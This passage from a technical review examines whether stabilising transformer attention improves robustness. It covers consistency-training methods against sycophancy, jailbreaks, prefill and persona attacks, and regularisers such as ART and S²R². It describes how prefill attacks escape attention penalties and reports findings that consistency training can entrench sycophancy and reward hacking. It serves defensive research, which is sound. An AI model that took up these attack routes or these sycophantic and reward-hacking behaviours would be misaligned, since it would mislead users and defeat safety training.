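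These repairs helped, whereas restoring clean attention did harm in Zhu and colleagues' work, but the experiments also differ in ways other than what they restored. Vardhan and Teja used random disturbances rather than typos and measured prediction loss rather than correct answers. Their pattern also reversed in another model, OPT-1.3B, where the repair recovered 27.0% after rotation and 34.4% after changes in length.

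In one of their comparisons, the direction of the change in attention entropy was a poor guide to how much of the damage passed through attention. Rotation raised the entropy in Pythia-410M and lowered it slightly in Pythia-1.4B, yet restoring the attention outputs undid a similar share of the damage in both models (23.8% in Pythia-1.4B).

Chan and colleagues restored the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 one at a time by copying each head's clean output into the perturbed run, then calculated how much of the added prediction loss disappeared. They used the two edits that keep the token count, random tokens and shuffling, at the 30% rate. The table gives the Spearman correlations between this recovery and the head scores described earlier.

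| Head score | Recovery after random tokens | Recovery after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.736 | 0.603 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Previous-token | 0.147 | −0.011 |
| Induction | −0.153 | −0.017 |

Restoring heads with high copying scores tended to help the most. Chan and colleagues averaged the records for each head and controlled for its layer and the norm of its value and output matrices. The correlation between copying score and recovery was still 0.733 for random tokens (95% interval 0.618 to 0.822) and 0.505 for shuffling (0.356 to 0.643). They don't claim that copying causes the recovery, because these heads may have more influence on the output overall. The correlations also compare heads only with each other and don't measure how much any of them recovered, so even the best could have repaired only a little.

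This experiment also doesn't isolate attention weights, because replacing a head's whole output restores its values too. The replacement could therefore recover a lot of the loss even if the head's attention had barely moved. The copying score doesn't measure where the head attends.

Together with the earlier entropy correlations, these results give another reason for doubt, because the heads whose attention changes most are apparently not the ones whose repair helps most. Induction heads tended to spread their attention the most under both edits, but induction scores had almost no positive relationship with recovery. Copying scores were only weakly related to the entropy change but strongly related to recovery. This evidence is indirect, since Chan and colleagues don't correlate each head's entropy change with its own recovery.

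Evidence from switching heads off is equally mixed. In one comparison in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, removing "typo heads", those that respond most strongly to misspellings, left accuracy at 92% on correctly spelt words and 82% on misspelt ones. Removing random heads left it at 99% and 94%. The typo heads therefore matter for clean text as well as for misspellings. The paper also acknowledges that its method can't distinguish heads that repair typos from heads that typos damage.

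Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found less dependence on particular heads. They trained a ten-layer attention-only transformer to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. Accuracy, averaged over the layers they tested, stayed close to normal when they removed half or even all of the eight heads in a single layer. That average could hide one layer that matters a lot, and other layers may compensate for the removed heads.

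They also traced which positions carried the damage by copying clean internal vectors into the corrupted run, one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Garg and Beck found that the effect moved in broadly the same way in pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters when they misspelt or replaced words.

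Attention must carry this damage from the misspelt words to the answer, but it can do so through changed values alone.

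## Does training a model to keep its attention fixed make it more robust?

When Zhu and colleagues forced clean attention scores onto misspelt maths problems, their models did worse. Training is a less disruptive way to stabilise attention, because the rest of the model can adapt. Gautam and colleagues tried this with Attention Consistency Training (AttCT), which almost eliminated the effect of misleading hints on multiple-choice answers. Its results were mixed on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and it failed against several other kinds of pressure. It is also unclear whether the successes come from steadier attention.

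### Building the penalty

An attention-consistency penalty needs pairs of prompts, one clean and one perturbed, that should get the same answer. The model processes both, and the penalty grows with the difference between their attention patterns at matching tokens. In general form, training minimises

L = L_task + λ · mean D(A_clean, A_perturbed)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, D is a distance such as JSD, and the mean runs over the chosen layers, heads and tokens. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

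If training can change both attention patterns, the model can reduce the penalty to zero in useless ways. For example, every head could spread its attention evenly on every prompt, or put all of it on the first token. The two patterns would then match, but the heads could no longer pick out relevant words. The usual remedy is to compute the clean pattern with the original weights and use it as a fixed target, so that training changes only the perturbed pattern.

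The penalty's effect also depends on how it treats added text. Suppose a token attends to three words of a clean question with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). When a hint is added before the question, half of the attention goes to the hint, and the weights on the question halve to (0.35, 0.1, 0.05). If the penalty rescales these three weights to sum to one, they match the clean weights and the JSD is zero. If it counts the hint as a fourth position with a clean weight of zero, the JSD is 0.216. Only the second version discourages the model from attending to the hint. Gautam and colleagues don't specify which version AttCT uses.

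The penalty takes a lot of memory because it needs the full attention matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about a billion attention weights (32 × 32 × 1,000²). At two bytes each, these weights take up about 2 gigabytes, and doubling the length of the prompt quadruples that. The vectors passed between layers take up only about 0.26 gigabytes for the same prompt. The penalty also slows training, because it needs matrices that fast attention software normally avoids storing.

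### One training step

AttCT pairs each clean prompt with a wrapped one and uses JSD as the distance:

L_AttCT = 1/(|S|·H·n) · Σ JSD(A_clean, A_wrapped)

The sum runs over the layers in the set S, the H heads in each layer, and the n tokens that the two prompts share. By default, AttCT has no L_task term, so this is the whole loss.

Only a LoRA adapter is trained, and the rest of the model stays frozen. Switching the adapter off recovers the original model, so a single copy in memory can supply both the target attention pattern and the one being trained. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate an earlier version of itself.

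```
for each pair (clean, wrapped):
    switch the adapter off
    A_clean = attention weights on the clean prompt     # fixed target
    switch the adapter on
    A_wrapped = attention weights on the wrapped prompt
    match the tokens that both prompts share
    loss = average JSD over layers, heads and shared tokens
    compute the gradient of the loss for the adapter only
    after every 8 pairs, update the adapter
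```

This loss does not penalise the trained model for changing its behaviour on clean prompts, because the adapter is off whenever the model reads one during training. This did little harm in practice. After training against hints, accuracy on clean questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in each of five models.

Gautam and colleagues describe the adapter inconsistently. In their main description, they attach it to the query, key, value and output matrices, but in their ablations and one later experiment, they say that AttCT's default is only the query and value matrices. Either way, training can change the value matrices, and therefore the content that heads pass on as well as where they attend. They also say that they match tokens by character position, but a summary on the forum LessWrong by Gautam, Shah and colleagues describes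 matching the longest ending the two prompts share.

### Matching other parts of the model

Three alternative methods use the same kind of prompt pairs but match something other than attention. Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt.

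Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains a model so that its residual stream on a wrapped prompt, which adds text such as a user's wrong suggestion, matches its residual stream on the clean prompt. The residual stream is the vector for each token that every layer adds its results to. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) define the loss as the average of ‖h_wrapped − h_clean‖² over layers and matching tokens, where h is the residual vector and h_clean is a fixed target. Before training, they tested the idea by copying clean vectors into runs on wrapped prompts. Copying every layer and prompt position raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, while copying a single layer raised it to 65%. When they trained on all positions, the model's behaviour diverged, so they matched only the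 tokens in the prompts' shared ending.

Gautam and colleagues introduced MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) alongside AttCT. It matches activity inside each layer's MLP, the network that processes each token separately after attention, by penalising the angle between the vectors from the clean and wrapped inputs. The MLP's weights stay frozen, so the adapter has to change the attention output that reaches it.

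The table compares the four methods. The bias rate is how much more often a model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it. If the model picks that answer 10% of the time without the suggestion and 40% with it, the bias rate is 30 percentage points. The bias ratio divides the bias rate after training by the bias rate before. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Test | Untrained | AttCT | ACT | MLPCT | BCT |
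|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints on held-out questions (bias ratio) | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Hints on MMLU (bias ratio) | 1.00 | 0.085 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Agreement with the user's opinions | 90% | 84% | 80% | 84% | 78% |
| Jailbreak success on ClearHarm | 35% | 27% | Unclear | 37% | 36% |
| Extra compliance from prefill attacks | 44 points | 41 points | 65 points | 0 points (with BCT added) | 0 points |
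| Adoption of harmful personas | 93% | 49% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| High distress after 20 rejections | 62% | 85% | 90% | 89% | 0% |

The first four rows are averages over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the prefill row is an average over two models, and the last two rows each come from a single model.

### Misleading hints

AttCT's best result is on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. On held-out questions, it reduced the average bias rate from 28.9 points to 0.5, while ACT reduced it to 1.1. ACT did better on MMLU, with 0.4 points to AttCT's 2.7. Both methods nearly remove this bias, and the differences between them are too small to show that matching attention is better than matching the residual stream.

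The comparison with BCT is less reliable, because BCT did much better in earlier work. Irpan and colleagues found BCT and ACT about equally good at reducing sycophancy in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Gautam and colleagues don't report doing this, and one of their results also suggests that they undertrained BCT. In Gemma-3-27B, training with BCT on sycophancy examples cut the held-out bias ratio to 0.66, but training with it on jailbreaks, with no sycophancy examples, cut the ratio to 0.42.

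The gains also depend on the type of test. The training prompts contain wrong hints much like those in the bias tests. On a set of 999 questions testing whether a model echoes its user's opinions, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, AttCT only lowered agreement from 90% to 84%. BCT lowered it to 78%, largely because one model fell to 46%, while the other four still averaged 88%. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods improves results much on this benchmark.

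### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Gautam and colleagues trained on requests that a model refused in plain form but answered in at least one wrapper. They measured how often attacks succeeded on 100 prompts from each of three collections. The table gives the success rates before and after AttCT.

| Model | ClearHarm | JBB | Held-out WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% → 23% | 42% → 11% | 32% → 21% |
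| Gemma-3-27B | 49% → 24% | 34% → 14% | 29% → 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 31% | 19% → 17% | 31% → 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% → 30% | 20% → 18% | 17% → 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% → 27% | 2% → 22% | 5% → 25% |

The Gemma models improved substantially on the first two collections, but Qwen3-4B became much easier to jailbreak on all three. An increase from 6% to 27% on 100 prompts is far too large to be due to chance. Qwen3-4B already refused almost everything, so it had only 65 training requests, while each of the other models had at least 137. On held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, the source of the training data, the average jailbreak success rate rose slightly, from 23% to 25%.

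Attack success rates on ClearHarm ranged from 6% to 51% across the five models before AttCT training and from 23% to 31% after it. The safest model's rate therefore rose from 6% to at least 23%, whereas it should have stayed low if AttCT simply taught models to ignore wrappers.

The paper doesn't settle how AttCT compares with ACT. Gautam and colleagues write that AttCT is within error bars of ACT on jailbreaks. But they state in the caption to their per-model results that they didn't evaluate ACT on jailbreaks, yet their summary includes three jailbreak success rates for ACT, all close to those of the untrained models. These rates are identical to BCT's, so they may be a copying error.

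Irpan and colleagues found that jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 38.1% of the time after ACT but only 5.7% after BCT. But the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked dangerous after BCT, compared with 88.3% after ACT. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) gives ACT a harder test by training small attacker models against each defended model, and reports lower attack success on open-weight reasoning models. AttCT has not been tested this way.

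### Personas and repeated rejection

A persona attack fills the prompt with harmless biographical facts about someone, such as Hitler or Stalin, until the model begins to answer as that person. With 32 facts, the untrained model adopted harmful personas 93% of the time. AttCT reduced this to 49%, while BCT and MLPCT reduced it to zero. AttCT also reduced adoption of benign personas by about as much, from 97% to 52%, so its effect was not specific to harmful ones.

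A judge model also scored how safe the answers were, from 0 to 100. AttCT raised the average from 11 to 49 for harmful personas and from 90 to 98 for benign ones. MLPCT lowered the benign score to 60, so its complete suppression of personas did some damage. All methods used only facts about Hitler as training data, but AttCT's adoption rate for Hitler himself rose from 50% to 67%. That increase is one response out of six, so only the averages over many personas are very informative. Gautam and colleagues name the model as Gemma-3-27B in their main results but Gemma-2-27B in the appendix.

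AttCT also worsened Gemma-3-27B's tendency to produce text that resembles distress when users reject every answer it gives. After 20 neutral rejections in everyday conversations, a judge rated 62% of the untrained model's replies as highly distressed, compared with 85% after AttCT and zero after BCT. Ordinary instruction training also raised the rate, to 78%, so much of AttCT's increase may be a general effect of fine-tuning. On maths puzzles, AttCT barely changed the rate of highly distressed replies but raised the average distress score from 4.5 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, while instruction training lowered it to 3.2.

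Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a suitable target. A hint adds only a short piece of text to the question, but here the perturbed prompt added a whole conversation. The penalty covered the question, the latest answer and the rejection, while the clean prompt contained only the question, so most of the text it covered had no clean counterpart. BCT avoids this problem because it trains the model to give a calm reply, whatever attention pattern produces it.

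The side effects of this training are uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix disagree about what the ClearHarm scores measure. The BCT-trained model's score rose from 0.49 to 0.87. The main text describes this as a rise in successful jailbreaks and cites it as evidence that consistency training can backfire. The appendix describes it as a rise in refusals, which would be an improvement. According to the appendix, AttCT lowered refusals from 0.49 to 0.39.

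Gautam and colleagues tested a sixth threat with BCT but not AttCT. Developers can fine-tune a model on harmful data under a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour, so that the model misbehaves less without that prompt. In three models trained this way on dangerous sports advice, restoring the prompt brought the behaviour back in 29% to 40% of responses. When the researchers applied BCT with the system prompt as the wrapper, these rates fell to nearly zero.

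### Why text after the prompt escapes the penalty

A prefill attack forces words into the model's reply, after the prompt, so attention over the prompt stays the same. AttCT's loss and gradient therefore start at zero, and training doesn't change the adapter. The same applies to ACT and MLPCT, because the prompt tokens' vectors are also identical.

BCT compares predictions at the positions of the forced words, where the attack does have an effect, and it eliminated the extra compliance in both models. After AttCT, the extra compliance fell from 52 to 46 points in Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 36 in Gemma-3-27B. After ACT, it rose from 36 to 80 points in Gemma. A loss of zero can't explain this increase, so another part of the training or evaluation must have caused it.

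A milder version of this problem can occur with wrappers inside the prompt. If a user writes the hint after the question, the question's tokens can't attend to it, so the loss at those tokens is zero. Only tokens after the hint, such as the marker that ends the user's turn, can contribute. Irpan and colleagues note that matching only the shared ending makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, though ACT still reduced them in practice. An attention penalty would likewise be zero for every word before a typo.

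### Which design choices mattered

Gautam and colleagues varied AttCT's settings in Gemma-3-4B, using 4,000 sycophancy prompts. The choice of layers made little difference. The bias rate on MMLU was 51.7 points before training, 0.5 after training with the loss applied to all layers, and less than 0.1 with it applied to only the last quarter of them. Using only the last quarter would cut the memory needed for the attention matrices by three quarters.

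This doesn't show that sycophancy arises in the late layers, because late attention depends on vectors from every earlier layer, and the gradient can change the adapter in all of them. Irpan and colleagues tested ACT differently, by restricting which layers could train. With only the second half of Gemma 2 2B trainable, the model resisted wrong suggestions 60% of the time instead of 64%.

Mixing in ordinary data was the most harmful change. Gautam and colleagues added a loss that kept the model's predictions on general instructions close to the original ones. They added it because AttCT had seemed to make the model incoherent, but an unrelated bug turned out to be the cause. At the highest mixing ratio, AttCT reduced the MMLU bias rate by 56% instead of 99%. Even at a ratio of 0.1, the bias rate on held-out questions rose from 2.3 to 10.2 points. Developers who combine the penalty with other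 training would have to balance the two carefully.

The comparison that led to JSD didn't measure robustness, so another distance might work better or worse. The MLPCT ablation did measure bias, and 7.0 points remained with cosine distance, compared with 35.8 with a normalised squared distance. But for vectors of length one, the squared distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two losses should differ only in scale. Much of the gap may therefore come from the penalty's weight rather than the choice of distance.

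Checks on general ability found little damage, but the check on the Gemma models looks faulty. After all four methods and both kinds of training, each Gemma model's average score on three benchmarks matched its original score to three decimal places. Such exact matches are implausible for models whose behaviour had changed so much, and the evaluation may not have switched the adapters on. The Llama and Qwen scores do vary, and with AttCT they fell by at most 1.3 points.

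### Is attention the active ingredient?

Steadier attention may not be the reason AttCT succeeds with hints. ACT and MLPCT also reduce the bias, without measuring attention weights, and training with any of the three methods lowers the losses of the other two. Training with BCT mainly lowers BCT's own loss.

Gautam and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism in Gemma-3-4B by measuring how each method changed the model's internal vectors on 300 prompts with hints. At layer 13, AttCT, ACT and MLPCT changed these vectors in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 at the attention outputs and 0.79 at the MLP outputs (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). BCT's changes were unrelated to those of the other three methods at layer 13 and pointed partly the opposite way at layer 28. Ordinary instruction training didn't produce the shared direction either.

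They also found that the residual stream carries the effect. When they added a method's direction to the original model and then subtracted the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer, the effect on the answer disappeared, including for BCT. This result was almost inevitable, because layers in a transformer communicate only through the residual stream.

Another test used prompts on which the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and a consistency-trained model answered correctly. Copying one residual vector at layer 26 from the ACT-trained model into the original corrected 78% of these answers. This is strong evidence that a single vector can hold most of the correction. But the test excluded prompts that the original model answered correctly, where the same swap might have introduced errors. A vector that late in the network may also already contain the chosen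 answer, so the result doesn't show whether attention produced the correction.

Their work on jailbreaks gives more reason to doubt the role of attention. They put harmful requests into several wrappers and compared cases where three models complied to cases where they refused. The wrappers drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the models complied or refused. They also tried to reduce compliance by intervening on selected attention heads. Biasing the heads' attention scores had weak and inconsistent effects, while removing the heads' entire output reduced compliance much more.

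A better test would train only the query and key matrices, so that the adapter could change what a head retrieves only by changing where attention goes. Every adapter setting that Gautam and colleagues report for AttCT includes the value matrices. Another test would copy the trained model's attention weights into the original model while keeping the original values. If the bias disappeared, steadier attention would be enough to explain the gain, but if it didn't, attention could still contribute alongside other changes.

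### When the clean answer is the wrong target

A consistency penalty does not depend on whether the clean answer is correct. Gemma-3-4B gets 58% of clean MMLU questions right. If its training questions are about as hard, roughly four in ten of AttCT's targets come from runs that ended in a wrong answer.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to show particular faults, then measured how often the fault appeared before and after consistency training. Africa also supervised the AttCT work, so the two projects are not independent. The table gives the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, over 20 runs.

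| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored (reward hacking) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading cues in reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of the 20 runs. BCT made it worse in 13, which could be chance. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with earlier results to the model's starting point. In their view, a model that is already sycophantic often gives sycophantic answers to clean prompts too, and training then reinforces them. They suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens stable ones. They didn't test AttCT, which plausibly carries the same risk because it is similar to ACT, but their results don't show how large that risk would be.

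Screening the clean answers lowers this risk. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model originally behaved safely, and warned that without this filter, training could make it consistently unsafe. Prior safety training may also help. In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base versions of Llama 3.1, but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions.

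Even a correct answer to the original prompt is a bad training target if the edit changes what the answer should be. Pairing "A beagle is a type of" with "A beagle is not a type of" would train the model to disregard the word "not". Users' hints raise the same issue because some of them are right. The tests of AttCT measure resistance to wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored everything users said about the answer would get a perfect score. Adding prompts with correct hints, or with new facts that should change the answer, would show whether the model had learned to ignore only misleading text or useful text as well.

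### Typos and paraphrases

A brief search found no independent replication of AttCT, and no study that tested a penalty on attention shifts using typos or paraphrases. Li and colleagues train models on perturbed prompts, but they restrain attention indirectly, by limiting the growth of LoRA updates.

The closest comparison for paraphrases is a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which tested several training methods on four models. One method, PPCL, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to match the model's output probabilities across different wordings of a prompt, while another, CoIN, aligns its hidden vectors. Both helped on the training distribution, but the gains didn't carry over to the test distribution, and neither method reliably reduced how much results on individual examples varied with the wording. Neither penalises attention, so these results are only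 indirect evidence, but an attention penalty could fail in the same way, by making the model stable only for the kinds of rewording it was trained on.

A model may need to shift its attention to piece together a word that a typo has split, as the harm from transplanting clean attention scores may indicate. If so, a penalty that matched every fragment's attention to the clean word's would suppress that shift. A more cautious penalty would look at attention from later words, compare the total on the fragments with the amount on the clean word, and leave the fragments' own attention rows free. To show that stable attention caused any gain in accuracy, researchers would also need to compare this penalty with ordinary fine-tuning on the same misspelt prompts.

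## Do indirect limits on attention shifts improve robustness?

AttCT compares a model's attention on two versions of a prompt and penalises the difference. Other methods restrain attention without that comparison, by limiting how much a head's output can change when its input changes, how far fine-tuning can move the query and key matrices, or how much the model can rely on any one attention weight. Papers on some of these methods report large gains in robustness, but there is little evidence that steadier attention produced those gains.

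### Penalising sensitivity

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, train classifiers whose attention layers react less to small changes in their input. The name stands for Attention-Regularized Transformer. Their penalty uses the Attention Sensitivity Tensor, a large table of numbers that pairs every input entry with every output entry. Each number T is an upper limit on a derivative:

|∂O_if / ∂X_jg| ≤ T_ifjg

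Here X_jg is entry g of token j's vector, and O_if is entry f of the attention output at token i. The limit T_ifjg has to hold for every input in a chosen range. If an edit within that range changes each X_jg by δ_jg, O_if can change by at most Σ_jg T_ifjg |δ_jg|. For example, if an edit changes only two entries, each by 0.1, and their limits are 0.5 and 2, O_if changes by at most 0.25.

To find the limits, Bouri and colleagues differentiate O = AV:

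∂O_if / ∂X_jg = A_ij W_gf + Σ_m A_im (b_m − Σ_l A_il b_l) V_mf

W is the value matrix, and b_m is the rate at which token i's score for token m changes with X_jg. The first term is the value path, the effect of a changed value under fixed attention weights. The second is the attention path, which follows from the softmax derivative given earlier. They then work out the range that each quantity can take, carry the ranges through the formula and keep the largest absolute value. The training loss adds up all the limits in all layers:

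L = (1 − λ) L_task + λ Σ T

This penalty needs only one version of each text. It restrains much more than attention weights, because every limit includes the value path. Suppose a row has weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the value matrix is a single number, w. The value path contributes 0.7w, 0.2w and 0.1w, for a total of w. The total stays the same if the row changes to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). A smaller value matrix can reduce this part of the penalty, but steadier attention weights can't.

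A smaller value matrix also reduces the attention path, since V is a factor in it. In a standard transformer, another learned matrix multiplies the heads' output before it joins the residual stream, and the tensor as defined doesn't include that matrix. Training could therefore halve the penalty without changing the model's behaviour, by halving the value matrix and doubling the later one.

Bouri and colleagues measured the penalised quantity after training. Its total for layer 6 of an image model fell from 833 to 0.04, which they interpret as more stable attention. A roughly 20,000-fold reduction almost certainly required the value path to shrink too. They never compared the attention weights on clean and perturbed inputs, so the weights may have moved as much as before.

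### How much did ART help?

The text tests used BERT-base on IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). Three automatic attacks edited 1,000 test examples from each dataset, changing up to 40% of the words to try to flip the model's answer. TextFooler substitutes synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a BERT model to choose replacements, and TextBugger combines typos with word swaps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately harmful changes to its word vectors, and DSRM estimates the risk from such changes without generating attacks.

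| Dataset and training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, ordinary | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 |
| IMDB, DSRM | 93.4 | 56.3 | 54.1 | 67.2 |
| IMDB, ART | 91.9 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| QNLI, ordinary | 90.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| QNLI, FreeLB++ | 91.1 | 16.4 | 20.7 | 30.2 |
| QNLI, DSRM | 90.1 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 37.1 |
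| QNLI, ART | 90.7 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 42.3 |

These are big improvements with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but ART's lead over the best competing defence is sometimes small. Text-CRS, a certified defence, scored 84.4% on IMDB under TextFooler, 0.9 points below ART.

The strength of the penalty made little difference. Accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler stayed between 81.5% and 85.3% as λ went from 0.1 to 0.9, although this raised the penalty's weight relative to the task loss 81-fold. Perhaps even the weakest setting removes enough sensitivity, or perhaps training satisfies the penalty through rescaling and something else produces the gain. Reported clean accuracy in the same test is above 99.6% at eight of the nine settings, compared with 91.9% in the main results. Ordinary BERT gets 92.1%, so the higher figures are hard to believe for unseen reviews.

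The image results are more mixed. Bouri and colleagues trained three small vision transformers on three datasets and attacked them with FGSM, which changes every pixel in one step along the gradient of the loss, and PGD-2, which takes two steps. On CIFAR-10, ART raised ViT-S's accuracy under PGD-2 from 22.4% to 48.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.1%. On CIFAR-100, DeiT-Ti lost 6 points of clean accuracy, but ConViT-Ti gained 21, rising from 64.7% to 85.7%. A robustness penalty alone is unlikely to produce that gain, so ConViT-Ti may have had some other advantage, such as pretraining.

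ART's lead over the best rival was larger under PGD-2 than under FGSM in eight of nine comparisons, although Bouri and colleagues argue that ART should help most against FGSM because the penalty limits sensitivity to small steps. In ViT-S on CIFAR-100, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD-2 (26.3%) than under FGSM (25.5%), although two steps should usually do at least as much harm as one. This may be because ART shrinks the gradients these attacks follow, so the attacks miss errors that still exist. Attacks that don't use gradients, or that take many more steps, would test this. The concern applies less to TextFooler, which needs only the model's outputs.

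ART also adds little training time, perhaps too little for the method as described. An epoch on IMDB took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training and 49.53 for FreeLB++. Yet with 256 tokens, the tensor for a single BERT head has about 3.2 billion entries (256 × 64 × 256 × 768), and computing all of them for 144 heads would add more than 1% to the training time. The code presumably uses an approximation, so the penalty in the experiments may differ from the one in the equations.

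Bouri and colleagues also derive a guarantee that no edit below a certain size can change the answer. They calculate that size by dividing the gap between the top two classes' scores by a measure of sensitivity, and report that 93.8% of IMDB predictions are safe up to a distance of 1.0 between the word vectors. This is not a valid guarantee, because the proof limits only how far the predicted class's score can move. If that score is 3 and its rival's is 2, a fall of 0.6 looks safe, but the answer changes if the rival's score also rises by 0.6. The proof also assumes that the input reaches the classifier only through the attention output, whereas real transformers pass it along the residual stream too.

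### Limiting how far fine-tuning moves attention

Li and colleagues, whose segment-level attention measure appeared earlier, also propose a training method, S²R². It fine-tunes a model with LoRA to write summaries that keep their meaning when the source text contains typos, deletions, synonyms or paraphrases. The loss has three parts:

L = L_task + λ₁ L_segment + λ₂ L_norm

The segment loss looks for the part of a summary whose meaning has changed the most. The model processes the reference summary twice, once after the clean article and once after the perturbed one. Punctuation splits the summary into segments, and the average of the hidden vectors in each segment represents its meaning. An optimal-transport calculation then finds the cheapest way to pair the two sets of segments, where the cost of a pair is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. Each of the U clean segments thus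 receives a drift d_u, and the loss is

L_segment = (1/U) Σ_u d_u + (1/β) ln Σ_u exp(β d_u)

The first term is the average drift, and the second is a smooth version of the maximum. With drifts of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 and β = 20, the average is 0.08 and the smooth maximum is 0.203. About 95% of the second term's gradient goes to the third segment. An average alone would give all three segments the same weight, so a changed diagnosis in a medical summary might barely change the average.

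The norm term is the part that concerns attention. LoRA changes a weight matrix by ΔW = BAᵀ, where A and B are small trainable matrices. Li and colleagues give an informal bound on the change in segment-level attention, C:

‖C(x′) − C(x)‖ ≤ Γ₁ + Γ₂ (‖ΔW_Q‖ + ‖ΔW_K‖)

Γ₁ is the contribution of the edit itself, and Γ₂ collects constants that depend on the layer. The norm term therefore limits ‖ΔW‖ by penalising its upper bound, ‖B‖·‖A‖, summed over the query and key updates in every layer.

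The term never compares attention matrices, as Li and colleagues state. It also can't reduce Γ₁. A model with no update still shifts its attention as the pretrained model did, so the penalty pulls towards those shifts rather than towards smaller ones. If those shifts cause errors, the term could hold back an update that would have corrected them.

Li and colleagues compare S²R² with two methods that train for output consistency, R3F and SMART. R3F matches the model's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, and SMART does the same with inputs chosen to be especially disruptive. All three methods used LoRA. The main score is a combined risk, where lower is better:

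risk = 0.8 × change in meaning + 0.1 × change in ROUGE + 0.1 × share of words edited

The change in meaning and the share of words edited compare the model's summary of the clean article with its summary of the perturbed one. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary. The table's last column shows how much smaller the LoRA update was under S²R² than under SMART, by a complexity measure based on the size of its matrices.

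| Model and dataset | R3F | SMART | S²R² | Reduction in update complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.583 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 61% |
| BART, XSum | 0.419 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 39% |
| T5, PubMed | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.236 | 23% |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | 0.467 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 87% |

S²R² was slightly worse than SMART on CNN/DailyMail, equal on XSum and much better with T5. The tie with Mistral looks like a copying error, because putting the paper's averages into its formula gives 0.495 for S²R², the worst of the three methods. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for R3F and SMART.

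With that correction, S²R² did best relative to SMART where it shrank the query and key updates least, and worst where it shrank them most. Four comparisons across different models and datasets can't establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that smaller updates improve robustness.

The T5 result also depends on what the score measures. Ninety per cent of it measures how similar the two summaries are, so a model that wrote the same poor summary every time would score well. With S²R², T5's summaries changed little in meaning, but its ROUGE score changed by 32% under typos and 16% under synonyms, compared with 5% and 0.6% with SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that valid rewording may explain part of the ROUGE change. Their results tables give only relative changes in ROUGE, so they don't show how good the summaries were before the perturbation.

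On CNN/DailyMail, Li and colleagues report an average ROUGE change of 0.0012, which they describe as an 81% reduction compared with SMART. However, the changes for typos (0.0006), synonyms (0.0015) and paraphrases (0.0057) average 0.0026, which makes the reduction about 60%. The average would be 0.0012 if typos and synonyms slightly raised ROUGE, offsetting some of the loss from paraphrases.

S²R² did better than SMART when Li and colleagues tested BART on datasets it hadn't been trained on. When BART was trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on PubMed, its risk was 0.194 with S²R² and 0.333 with SMART. When it was trained on XSum and tested on CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 0.270 and 0.339. Li and colleagues attribute this transfer partly to the smaller updates, but the segment loss could account for all of it. They leave testing the norm term and the segment loss separately to future work,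 along with measuring attention shifts directly.

### Hiding attention weights at random

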